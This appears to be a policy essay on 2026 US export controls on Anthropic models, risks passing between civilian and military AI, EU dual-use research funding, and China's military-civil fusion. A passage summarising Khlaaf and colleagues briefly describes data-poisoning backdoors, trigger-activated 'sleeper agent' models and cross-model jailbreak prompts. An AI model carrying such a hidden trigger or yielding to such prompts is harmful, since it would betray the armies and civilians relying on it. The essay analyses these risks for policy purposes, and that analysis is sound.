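Lutnick cited two legal grounds, and lawyers found the first an odd choice. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end user". The rule applies to a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order applied to everyone in the world who was neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident. Most of the people who lost access, Canadians among them, don't work for military intelligence.

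Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence. But it calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds "without precedent". Earlier letters had usually named particular customers or destinations.

The order was both too broad and incomplete as a way of stopping diversion. Commerce could plausibly argue that a Russian agent can open an account in Toronto, or pay somebody there to pass on the models' answers. But an American could pass them on too, and the order let Americans keep using the models. Under a narrower rule that was already in force, American companies may not knowingly support military-intelligence users in the listed countries, even if they export nothing.

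The second ground, section 4817(b)(1) of the federal code on national defence, fits the order's breadth better because it isn't tied to a list of countries. It allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. But on 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same section requires. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked for the evidence of military-intelligence risk and Commerce's criteria for restoring access.

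Perhaps Commerce cited both provisions because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Section 744.22 lets it act quickly by private letter but concerns only a few countries, while section 4817 reaches further but requires a slower procedure. It is doubtful that Commerce can combine the speed of one with the breadth of the other.

### Is using a model an export?

Both grounds assume there is an export to control. Exports include sending an item abroad and releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States. When the engineer in Toronto uses Fable 5, the weights stay on the servers. Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might be trying to control, and the law treats each differently.

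The government's case is fairly strong for the weights, because they are the technology itself. An Anthropic researcher from India who works on them directly has probably received a deemed export, if the weights are a controlled item at all. But the argument doesn't cover customers, who never see the weights.

A reply from Fable might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop or use a product on the control list, such as certain tools for cyberattacks. This would give Commerce some power over Fable's replies to foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the order applied to the models as a whole and didn't identify any dangerous replies or any listed product they would help build. Nearly all the replies the order prevented would have been harmless.

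Commerce therefore needs to show that access itself is a "release". Its best argument is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. A developer who collected enough of Fable's answers could copy some of its abilities this way. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to its models.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers by comparing chatbot replies to object code, the form of a program that computers run and people find hard to read. Giving a foreign national in the United States source code, the form people write, can be a deemed export, but giving the same person object code is not, although a skilled engineer can recover some of the source code from it. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make a chatbot reply a release. BIS also wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology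 is not a release.

The bureau's past advice is an even bigger problem for Commerce. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting foreigners use software over the internet isn't an export if they can't download it. Companies still rely on those opinions, which remain on the BIS website. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), reads the November rule as narrowing the old position without entirely overturning it. BIS attached the new licence requirement to the chips in the data centre, which suggests that its lawyers weren't confident it had a general power to control remote use.

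Congress has considered giving BIS that power. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreigners who use a controlled item through a network connection. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it then went to the Senate's banking committee, where it remained in August. Critics of the June order cite the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks the power today. The bill is reasonable but not conclusive evidence of that, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle doubt about whether a power already exists.

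Anthropic could also have argued in court that the regulations exempt published software, but it didn't. That argument seems weak for Fable, since the public could use the model but nobody outside the company could obtain a copy.

Commerce would probably have lost a case about ordinary customers, and would have had a better chance in one about the foreign employees who handle weights. But a court may never decide either question. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada who lost access to Fable, sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The 2018 act also exempts export decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A customer like Legion therefore has to argue that Commerce exceeded its legal powers, which is harder than showing that a decision was unreasonable.

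### Why open-weight models escape

The June order worked in the narrow sense that both models were offline within hours. That was possible only because Anthropic runs them on servers it controls or rents. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, thousands of people would have had copies by 12 June, and no letter to the company could have recalled them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that developers lose control once they publish, so controls have to work at the right "chokepoints".

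Few points of control remain once a model's weights are published. American export rules generally don't cover published software, and the AI Diffusion Rule explicitly exempted open weights. The Commerce Department could try to stop an American developer before it published, though a court might treat that as a restraint on speech. The department can also restrict the chips people need to run a large model. Chip restrictions slow an army that wants to serve thousands of officers at once, but they hinder a small team with a few good machines much less, especially as models get cheaper to run.

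Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the US government can't control their release. Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has published the weights of other models in the same family. Kimi found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and reproduced the exploit demonstration. A foreign intelligence service could therefore have got the Amazon researchers' results without using Fable.

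Controls on closed models can still be useful, because the most capable closed models are ahead of the open ones, and a delay of some months can matter a lot to defenders repairing their software. But a control that covers only hosted American models gives foreign users a reason to switch to open-weight models, which have weaker safeguards or none, and whose makers can't see how people use them.

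### The satellite precedent

The United States has put a commercial technology under military-style export control before, and people still argue about the results. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American communications satellite crashed shortly after take-off. Engineers from the satellite's maker, Loral, took part in a review of the accident, and a congressional committee later concluded that American companies had helped China improve its rockets, and potentially its missiles. In 1998 Congress ordered the government to move commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's dual-use list to the munitions list, and the change took effect in March 1999.

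From then on, a television satellite for a Canadian or French broadcaster needed the same kind of licence as a weapon, and so did many of its parts. Foreign buyers faced delays and uncertainty. The law cut off American technology, as Congress intended, but it also created a market for a substitute. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space began to offer satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and China launched several of them.

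The Aerospace Industries Association, a lobby group for American manufacturers, estimated in 2012 that its industry had lost $21 billion in satellite sales between 1999 and 2009. It also said the American share of commercial satellite exports had fallen from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, space companies reported much smaller losses from the munitions rules, roughly $1 billion to $2 billion in sales between 2009 and 2012.

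The lobby's estimate is nearly $2 billion a year, and the survey's is between $250 million and $500 million. They cover different years and count different things, so they should differ somewhat. But the higher estimate depends on how much Americans would have sold without the transfer. Demand for satellites fell after the telecoms crash of 2000 and 2001, and European manufacturers were improving. The market-share figures start four years before the transfer, so part of the decline may have come before it. The companies in the survey also had an interest in blaming regulation for lost contracts. The transfer seems likely to have cost the industry billions of dollars in total, though probably well short of $21 billion.

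Congress allowed a partial reversal in January 2013, and in November 2014 most commercial communications satellites returned to Commerce Department control. Exports to China remained forbidden. After more than fifteen years, the government had something like the rule it could have written in 1999, strict for China and lighter for allies.

The June order repeated part of the original mistake by treating a Canadian customer like a Chinese one. Lutnick corrected this in 18 days, partly because he had imposed the restriction by letter and could withdraw it the same way. The 1999 transfer was made by statute, so only Congress could change it. The statute's one advantage was that manufacturers knew the rules, whereas AI companies cannot tell what would prompt another letter.

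### Civilian goals that the controls cut across

The AI Action Plan of 2025 treats exports of American AI as a national goal, but the June order gave foreign governments a reason to buy elsewhere. It made a supplier disable Mythos for allies, who had been using it to look for weaknesses in their critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, wrote that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight", as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports. A week before the order, Trump had signed the memorandum that forbids suppliers to keep the power to disable AI on which American forces depend.

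The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that the episode was an effective advertisement for foreign alternatives. The order gave companies like Mistral free publicity, but it's too early to know how many customers left, and the satellite figures suggest that such losses are hard to measure even decades later.

Controls also conflict with the need for foreign researchers. Rozenshtein warns that a deemed-export rule on weights could bar some of the people best able to fix the problem the government is worried about, and in the longer term make it very hard for American laboratories to hire abroad. The order briefly kept Anthropic's foreign staff from using its newest models while the company was building the new classifier.

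The conflict over open weights is harder to resolve. The Action Plan encourages American developers to publish weights, partly so that the rest of the world doesn't build on Chinese ones. But once a capable model's weights are published, export controls can't recall them. An official can favour open weights for weaker models and controls for the strongest, but someone then has to set the threshold and move it as models improve.

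### Whether joint planning would have helped

The United States already had a national AI strategy that covered both exports and defence, so the omission of military use can't explain the June order, which is much closer to a coordination failure. Kessler told Congress that the order went through no interagency review, and that "is informed" letters, unlike licence decisions, don't require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

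Such a review would probably have improved the order. The State Department could have warned that allies relied on Mythos. Commerce's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could have checked whether weaker models gave the same results, as Anthropic did within days. Reviewers might also have asked how the order would affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick exempted them for Mythos two weeks later, so a narrower order was presumably possible from the start.

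It's less clear that the other departments would have stopped it. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order, and by then the Pentagon had been trying for months to exclude Anthropic. A review also takes time, and if the bypass had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, a week of meetings would have been a serious delay. A sensible procedure would let Commerce act at once but make the letter expire after, say, ten days unless the other departments agreed to extend it.

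The November chip rule had more planning behind it, though the comparison is a little unfair because the rule wasn't written in an emergency. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS released it at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which also wrote it. The rule sets a numerical threshold, names countries, exempts ordinary commerce and gives existing data centres 90 days to obtain a licence. Companies can comment on it, but it took effect before they could, and Morrison Foerster finds some of its legal claims contestable.

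Such planning can't give Commerce a legal power it lacks or make it possible to recall open weights after release. It also won't help if officials prefer to keep developers uncertain. When a congressman asked how the government would get the next laboratory to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A clear joint rule would make that threat less useful, because developers would know which releases it didn't cover.

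## How risks pass between civilian and military AI

Governments use export controls to keep civilian AI away from foreign armies, but their own armed forces can buy or download it. An army that adopts a commercial model takes on the model's flaws. A cloud provider or university laboratory that works for the army may become a lawful target in wartime or come under secrecy rules. Many experts on nuclear and cyber weapons also work in secret, so most people who build AI models lack access to some useful knowledge.

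### Commercial models in military hands

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that commercial AI spreads military capabilities to adversaries and brings new weaknesses into the armies that adopt it. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, and Whittaker is president of Signal, the encrypted messaging service.

Some critics think policymakers worry too much about whether AI models could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Armies already use AI for surveillance, intelligence and finding targets. A rule that covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation misses many of these uses, because a smaller model tuned to one military task can do that task better than a large general one.

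Their argument that capabilities spread has four steps:

1. AI companies train models on huge collections of text and images, which include personal information about civilians.
2. Information that helps a company aim an advertisement can also help an army identify and follow a person.
3. An adversary can recover some of this information by questioning the model. One kind of attack reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, and another extracts the record itself. Neither requires the weights.
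4. No reliable method removes the information afterwards. Attempts to make a model "unlearn" a record can even make the record easier to reconstruct.

Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power or on releasing model weights won't stop the spread. They want policymakers to consider requiring developers to remove personal data from training sets.

The second step is the weakest. A language model usually retains only patchy, outdated information about a private individual, and an intelligence service could buy fresher location records from a data broker. One of their examples suggests that the data in the model matters less than they think. Somebody connected camera glasses to a commercial face-recognition service, which found web pages about strangers, and a language model then worked out the strangers' names and jobs from those pages. The model was useful because it processed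 the pages quickly, which it could have done even if its developers had removed every private person's name from the training data. The argument is stronger for face-recognition systems, because developers train them on pictures of real people.

There is better evidence that commercial models bring in new weaknesses. An attacker can train a hidden fault into a model by planting material on web pages that developers are likely to collect. A "sleeper agent" model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a phrase in a message an army has intercepted. Researchers have also found prompts that each defeat the safeguards of several models, so an enemy could practise on a public chatbot before trying a military one.

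Military engineers normally guard against tampering through traceability, a record of every component and where it came from. Nobody can produce such a record for a model trained on much of the web and then adjusted with ratings from large numbers of contract workers. The US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, had similar concerns and did not recommend commercial models for operational use. The Pentagon has since used them operationally, including Claude at Central Command.

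Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that armies may need models that are not built on commercial ones. They accept that such models would still make mistakes and could leak training data through their answers.

Khlaaf and colleagues take their main evidence of harm to people from Gospel and Lavender, Israeli targeting systems that relied on personal information and, in their account, contributed to a large civilian death toll in Gaza. They acknowledge that neither is a general-purpose model. The two systems show what can happen when an army acts on bad predictions about people, but they don't show that a flaw in a commercial chatbot caused the deaths. Khlaaf and colleagues also cite simulations in which off-the-shelf models often recommended escalating a conflict.

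Armies have adopted commercial models, and laboratory tests have confirmed these models' weaknesses. The claim that an inherited flaw will kill people, or that an enemy will exploit one, still rests on experiments and comparisons with other systems. If either had already happened, military secrecy might well have kept it from the public.

### What armies have done with open weights

The best-known early case is ChatBIT, a tool meant to help with military intelligence and decisions. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built it by adapting an early version of Meta's open-weight model Llama. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them against someone who had already downloaded the model.

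Within days Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and the contractor Scale AI introduced a version called Defense Llama. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists both ChatBIT and Defense Llama as demonstrations, not as systems in service. So in 2024 there was good evidence that both armies were interested in Llama, but much less evidence that either depended on it.

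Chinese forces have since turned to domestic models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen procurement notices from Chinese military bodies that year mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. The state arms company Norinco had also shown a military vehicle that used it. Procurement notices are evidence of what officers wanted to buy, but offer little evidence of whether it worked. Still, they suggest that American limits on exporting model weights would now have little effect on the Chinese army.

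Open weights also change how flaws spread. If Mistral corrected a fault in one of its models, an army that had downloaded the weights would keep the old version until somebody there noticed the announcement, tested the new version and installed it. Mistral might not know that the army was using the model. But the army's engineers can examine an open-weight model for as long as they like without the company's help, which is harder with a closed model.

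### When civilian infrastructure becomes a target

Risks can also pass from military to civilian AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who include researchers at Harvard and the US Army War College, focus mainly on weapons that use AI to choose targets. They also warn that civilians and armed forces increasingly share the same cloud services, models and researchers, and that the civilian side could lose its legal protection as a result.

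Simmons-Edler and colleagues start from the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, under which a civilian object becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. A data centre that runs an army's targeting software seems to meet this test. They think a model, its training data, or a university laboratory whose work ends up in a weapon might meet it too, and even individual researchers who don't know about the military use. They want treaties or international norms to define when each of these becomes a lawful target.

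The worry about data centres is reasonable, but their summary gives only half of the legal test. Article 52(2) of the protocol also requires that destroying or capturing the object offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Bombing the university where somebody trained an open-weight model would usually fail that condition, because the enemy army already has a copy of the model. The attacker must also weigh the expected harm to civilians, which could be severe if a data centre also stores hospital records.

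The claim about researchers is the least convincing. Under the protocol's separate rule for people, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and the Red Cross's 2009 guidance generally treats weapons research as too indirect to count. The more realistic danger is probably that a researcher inside a lawful target could die in an attack on it. Lawyers disagree about whether data, including models and training data, is an "object" under these rules.

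Shared use can expose a civilian building to attack, as an older case shows. In April 1999 NATO bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade and killed 16 people. NATO said the broadcaster's equipment was part of the Yugoslav army's communications network. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal found the attack legally acceptable insofar as it aimed to disrupt that network, and recommended no investigation. The station was back on the air within hours, so the military gain was small. A lawyer could apply the committee's reasoning to a cloud provider with an army contract, because it doesn't depend on the technology.

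Suppose the French army and the Paris hospital ran their report summarisers in the same data centre. If the army's summaries helped commanders plan attacks, the building might become a lawful target, and the hospital would probably not know. Under the protocol, governments must keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible, and armies already run much of their classified work on separate equipment. The military work most likely to share a building with civilians is office work such as payroll, which contributes less to the fighting. The difficult cases are in between, such as logistics software that tracks where an army's ammunition is.

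A government could reduce this risk without a new treaty by telling its defence ministry which work may run on ordinary commercial servers. Such a rule would fit well in a strategy covering both civilian and military AI, because different ministries normally handle the hospital's cloud contract and the army's. It would protect civilians only against an enemy that respected the law.

### Secrecy in laboratories

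Simmons-Edler and colleagues also expect military interest to make civilian research less open. The gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small, so governments have a reason to restrict publication, travel and foreign staff. When officials are unsure how much a new method matters for war, they may restrict it to be safe. The paper's examples are mostly scenarios, such as a university laboratory that starts to work under classification rules and has to give up foreign partners.

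At least one such restriction has since happened. The export order of June 2026 kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's newest models for about two weeks. That harm was short, and a lasting loss of openness in AI research is still a prediction.

### Civil-only research money in Europe

The European Union has tried to use rules to keep publicly funded research civilian. Horizon Europe, its main research programme for 2021 to 2027, has "an exclusive focus on civil applications" under Article 7(1) of the regulation that set it up. The European Defence Fund pays for military research under its own rules.

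The EU is loosening the rule, starting with the European Innovation Council (EIC), the part of Horizon Europe that supports young companies whose technology is too risky for most investors.

| | Dual-use projects | Defence projects |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule (2021) | Only for their civil applications | Only through the European Defence Fund |
| Exception approved by Parliament in December 2025 | Eligible for the EIC's Accelerator if they also advance civilian use | Eligible for the EIC's scale-up scheme if they involve critical defence technologies |
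| EU governments' position for 2028–2034 | Some calls reserved for them, and eligible in open calls | Separate EIC calls, up to a share of the budget that is still undecided |

The exception is already in use. According to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026), small companies that develop AI with both civilian and military uses can now apply for grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million. Through a separate €100 million call for defence companies, an EU programme will buy shares in such firms directly for the first time.

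The change planned for 2028 is much broader. The Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), which sets out the governments' position, makes "dual-use by design" a principle of the whole programme. The text still leaves the cap on defence calls in the EIC blank. Under the draft budget, each percentage point would be worth about €390 million over seven years.

Supporters make a financial and a strategic case. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which contains the text of the December exception, says that small defence companies find it harder than others to raise money and that the European Defence Fund is too slow and inflexible to help them. It also says that firms whose products might have both civilian and military uses can't be sure what they may apply for. Science|Business reported in September 2025 that Eszter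 Lakos, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, thinks whoever wins the technological race will also dominate militarily. NATO's director of innovation, Nikos Loutas, said that new technology now comes largely from civilian companies and laboratories, and that Ukraine has shown how quickly and cheaply armies can adapt it.

Opponents worry that military work would change how researchers operate. René Repasi, a social democrat in the Parliament, told Science|Business that dual-use projects could bring confidentiality rules, limits on researchers from outside the EU, and more bureaucracy. The European University Association (EUA) makes a narrower objection. Its *Analysis of the Council of the EU's partial general approach on FP10* (2026) asks the EU to confine dual-use research to clearly identified calls with strong safeguards, and opposes defence-only projects in the EIC.

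The text of the exception partly supports Repasi. It lets the Commission limit dual-use calls to companies in the EU and selected partner countries, and exclude firms under foreign control. The defence scheme excludes most foreign-controlled firms by default. These limits are in force, but they apply only to the new kinds of project, and the text does not change the rules for civilian ones.

This containment depends on keeping the two kinds of project in separate calls, so EUA has a good point about 2028. If a dual-use project can appear in any open call, the security conditions might apply there too. The governments' text also treats the transfer of knowledge to foreign armies as a risk that the programme must manage. A team hoping to sell to a European army would have to keep its results from other armies, which is difficult if it publishes everything.

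The civil-only rule mostly protects researchers' working conditions, though, and never did much to keep their research away from armies. It governs the purpose of a project, and Horizon Europe encourages researchers to publish their results. If a university used a Horizon grant to train a vision model for counting wild birds and then released the weights, any army could download the model and retrain it to spot drones.

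The benefits of dropping the rule are as unproven as the costs, since the EIC opened its first defence call only in June 2026. Interest in dual-use funding is still growing. European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026) reports that a forthcoming study suggests the EU consider prioritising dual-use technologies in its next long-term budget. The rules aren't final. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee adopted its position on the new programme in November, but a plenary vote and talks with governments are still to come.

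### Knowledge that stays secret

A private company can't easily test whether its chatbot reveals nuclear secrets, because it isn't supposed to know them, and the government weapons scientists who do know them don't build the chatbots. In 2025, Anthropic worked around this problem together with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) quotes the company as saying that judging these risks is "challenging for a private company acting alone".

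They built a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. A student asking how a reactor works should pass, and somebody asking how to build a bomb should not. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes how they did it:

- The NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be dangerous, and the classifier was based on that list.
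- The developers generated more than 300 artificial prompts to test it, which avoided using real customers' conversations.
- The NNSA checked the classifier's verdicts on those prompts and helped to refine it.

With this arrangement, the agency could share a list of warning signs and check answers without teaching the company how to design a weapon.

Anthropic reports that the classifier was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests, and has since begun using it on conversations with Claude. On 300 prompts, that means about 12 mistakes. Allowing for chance, its accuracy on similar prompts is probably between 93% and 98%. This is a good result for a first test, but it doesn't show how the classifier performs among millions of ordinary users, where dangerous requests are extremely rare. If one conversation in a million were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation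 in a thousand, reviewers would see about a thousand false alarms for every real case. Anthropic reports that early experience with real conversations is encouraging, while FedScoop notes that the system can flag innocent ones.

The cooperation produced a nuclear classifier that the company uses. Nobody knows whether it has stopped anyone from building a weapon, and probably nobody ever will. It protects only models that a company hosts, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a classifier. Khlaaf and colleagues also think the danger it addresses already gets too much attention. A request to sort thousands of people's location records is closer to what worries them, and the classifier isn't designed to detect that.

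Nuclear weapons are probably the easiest subject for this approach, because a few government laboratories hold most of the sensitive knowledge and few people outside them have a good reason to ask for it. Expertise in biology is spread across universities, companies and health agencies, and research on a vaccine can look much like research on a weapon. In cyber security, a defender and an attacker may make the same request, and the classifier Anthropic trained after the June 2026 order interrupts a good deal of harmless programming.

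That order also shows what can go wrong when officials keep their knowledge to themselves. If Anthropic is right that officials gave it no technical details of the weakness, allied defenders lost access to Mythos because that knowledge wasn't shared. The feared case, in which a developer releases a truly dangerous model because nobody with a clearance could warn it, is still hypothetical.

The nuclear work doesn't seem to have needed a national strategy. It began with an earlier partnership in which the NNSA tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks, and Anthropic announced the classifier only a month after the AI Action Plan was published. A strategy could still help spread the method if it required other agencies with secret expertise to offer developers similar help. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could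 work with the NNSA too. But such arrangements depend on a company's relations with the government as a whole. The NNSA's stop-work orders of March 2026, for example, resulted from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

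## Joining civilian and military AI policy, or keeping them apart

China has done more than any other large country to plan civilian and military technology together, and Israel does something similar on a smaller scale. Their records are the closest available test of what other governments would gain or lose by doing the same. But both countries did so mainly to get better technology to their armies, so their records offer more evidence about how joint planning affects the supply of military technology than about how it affects safety.

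### How military-civil fusion should work

China's policy grew out of an older one that worked mostly in the other direction. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms companies to make civilian goods too, which would help the economy and make the companies more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it a central part of defence policy. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, describe two main mechanisms:

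- Closer ties between civilian and military organisations should let the People's Liberation Army (PLA) use technology that companies and universities developed for other purposes.
- Easier access to military contracts should let civilian companies compete with the state-owned groups that have long dominated them.

JOUAV, a drone maker from Chengdu, is roughly the kind of company the planners hope for. It also sells cameras, laser sensors and data-processing software, and says it has customers in 40 countries. In 2023 and 2024 it won 12 AI-related contracts from the PLA, mostly for drones and related technology. Other customers had presumably paid part of the cost of developing the products the PLA bought.

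The PLA advertises for such companies. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years. Most had small budgets and deadlines of a few months, and none was for a major weapons system. This suggests that the PLA wanted quick experiments from suppliers outside the traditional arms industry, which has struggled with AI. To reach those suppliers, the PLA had to describe sensitive needs in public, such as ways to detect American ships. Researchers in Washington could also read the requests, which are no longer online.

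### What the contracts show

Contract awards are better evidence than requests because they show who won. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts.

| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts won | Total value, where known | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
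| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 (estimated from the averages) | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Companies that report no state ownership won nearly half of these contracts, but the 40 state-owned companies received about 63% of the known contract value. Eleven of the fifteen most successful bidders were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. The newcomers are therefore real suppliers of AI to the PLA, though they mostly win smaller contracts.

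A company without declared state ownership isn't necessarily a civilian one. Sichuan Tengden, which won six contracts, makes combat drones. Its founder came from a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments have invested in it. It is a new arms company, so its success is evidence of more competition but not of technology moving from civilian to military use. The universities are better evidence of that. East China Normal University, which an Australian tracker of Chinese universities rates as low risk for defence ties, won five contracts.

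The contracts with published values total only $535.5 million over two years, about a thousandth of China's military spending. Classified contracts are missing from the data, and nobody can tell whether their suppliers are similar to those of the unclassified contracts.

It's even harder to know whether the policy caused any of this, and McFaul and colleagues call it unclear. Two-thirds of the companies without declared state ownership were founded after 2010, a period that included Xi's procurement reforms and a boom in Chinese technology generally. The data start in 2023, so they can't be used to count how many such companies won contracts before the reforms. The Pentagon also buys a lot of commercial AI without a fusion policy. I think the evidence suggests that fusion has probably widened the PLA's choice of suppliers somewhat, while state-owned companies remain sheltered from competition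 for major weapons.

None of this shows whether joint planning makes AI safer. If a Chinese hospital and a PLA headquarters found the same fault in a DeepSeek model, the contract data wouldn't show whether either had told the other.

### Israel's closer circle

Israel links civilian and military AI more through people than through policy documents. Its defence ministry's research directorate helps run the national AI programme. Conscription also connects the two sectors, because programmers who serve in intelligence units such as Unit 8200 often go on to found or join technology companies, and many return for reserve duty. The military's Talpiot programme, which began in 1979, sends a few dozen recruits a year to university for science degrees and then into defence research.

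There is no public count of Israeli contracts comparable to the Chinese one. Israel's technology industry also benefited from state-backed venture capital and the arrival of many engineers from the former Soviet Union, so its success doesn't show that joint planning works. Close civilian-military ties don't guarantee oversight either, and nothing public suggests that the civilian agencies in the AI programme examined how the army used its Gospel and Lavender targeting systems. A country without conscription would also find the Israeli arrangement hard to copy.

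### What fusion has cost Chinese companies and researchers

American law can treat a company as military because it contributes to China's military-civil fusion. Section 1260H of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to list "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States, and a company can qualify as a "military-civil fusion contributor". Listed companies can't contract with the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security, or receive certain funds from the Department of Energy.

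In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the car maker BYD to its list of Chinese military companies. The list now has 188 entries, up from roughly 130 a year earlier (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Tencent was already on it, so it now includes three of China's most prominent AI companies (Fortune, 2026).

The Pentagon's published reasons are brief. In the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), it calls Alibaba and Baidu military-civil fusion contributors because they are "affiliated with" China's industry ministry, but it doesn't explain what the affiliation consists of. The ministry licenses internet services, so any large Chinese internet company has dealings with it. Alibaba, Baidu and BYD deny that they belong on the list.

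Three rulings in August 2026 went at least partly against the Pentagon:

- On 7 August a federal judge temporarily barred it from enforcing the designation of WuXi AppTec. He found all three of its reasons factually deficient, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).
- On 14 August the D.C. Circuit ruled on the drone maker DJI. Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, accepted that DJI received state assistance through an official recognition, one of 1,636 that the government had granted. But the Pentagon had given no public reason for finding that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The lower court may now check the classified record, DRONELIFE (2026) reports, and DJI stays on the list in the meantime.
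- On 18 August the same court ruled for Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, held that the Pentagon should have shown the company its unclassified evidence and let it respond before the designation became final.

The rulings show how far the Pentagon has been able to stretch the idea of fusion on thin public evidence, though they don't clear any of these companies of military ties. The list also seems a poor guide to who supplies the PLA. JOUAV is on it, but in 2025 most of the non-state companies and research institutions in the contract data faced no American sanctions.

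The commercial damage looks modest so far. DJI told the court that it had lost major American customers, but it still leads the world market. Alibaba's American shares fell by 1% on the day it was added to the list. But the dispute has spread. On 22 June China imposed restrictions on 56 American entities, probably in response to the list, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026).

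Individual researchers have probably suffered more. In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers who had ties to institutions that "implement or support" China's military-civil fusion strategy. He didn't define those terms or name the institutions. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that produced both procurement studies, estimated that the rule could block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, or 16% to 27% of the Chinese students who start American graduate courses in science and engineering. CSET had low confidence in the estimate because it had to guess which universities and subjects officials had in mind. Time reports that the government revoked the visas of about 1,000 scholars. The House Select Committee on the CCP has since used fusion to argue for stricter screening.

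The United States would have restricted some Chinese companies and researchers whatever Beijing called its policy, since the PLA was modernising quickly. But the label "military-civil fusion" made it easier to treat an ordinary link with the Chinese state as a military one. Chinese companies seem to be aware of this. The Wire China (2024) found that listed companies were obscuring the name of a state fund for dual-use technology, and that the phrase was becoming rarer in major policy documents. This secrecy makes it harder for foreigners to identify the harmless companies.

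Canada or France could link its civilian and military AI policies while avoiding most of this harm. Foreign governments worry about military-civil fusion because China claims civilian technology for its army. Requiring test results to be shared would not give the armed forces a claim on civilian technology, although requiring universities to supply them might.

### Four proposals for linking the two

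| Proposal | Failure it would address | Law needed | Staff needed | Security clearance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defence AI strategy, following UNIDIR's guidelines | No office has the job of testing military AI or dealing with civilian agencies | None | A drafting team, then people to carry out and revise the plan | For any classified version |
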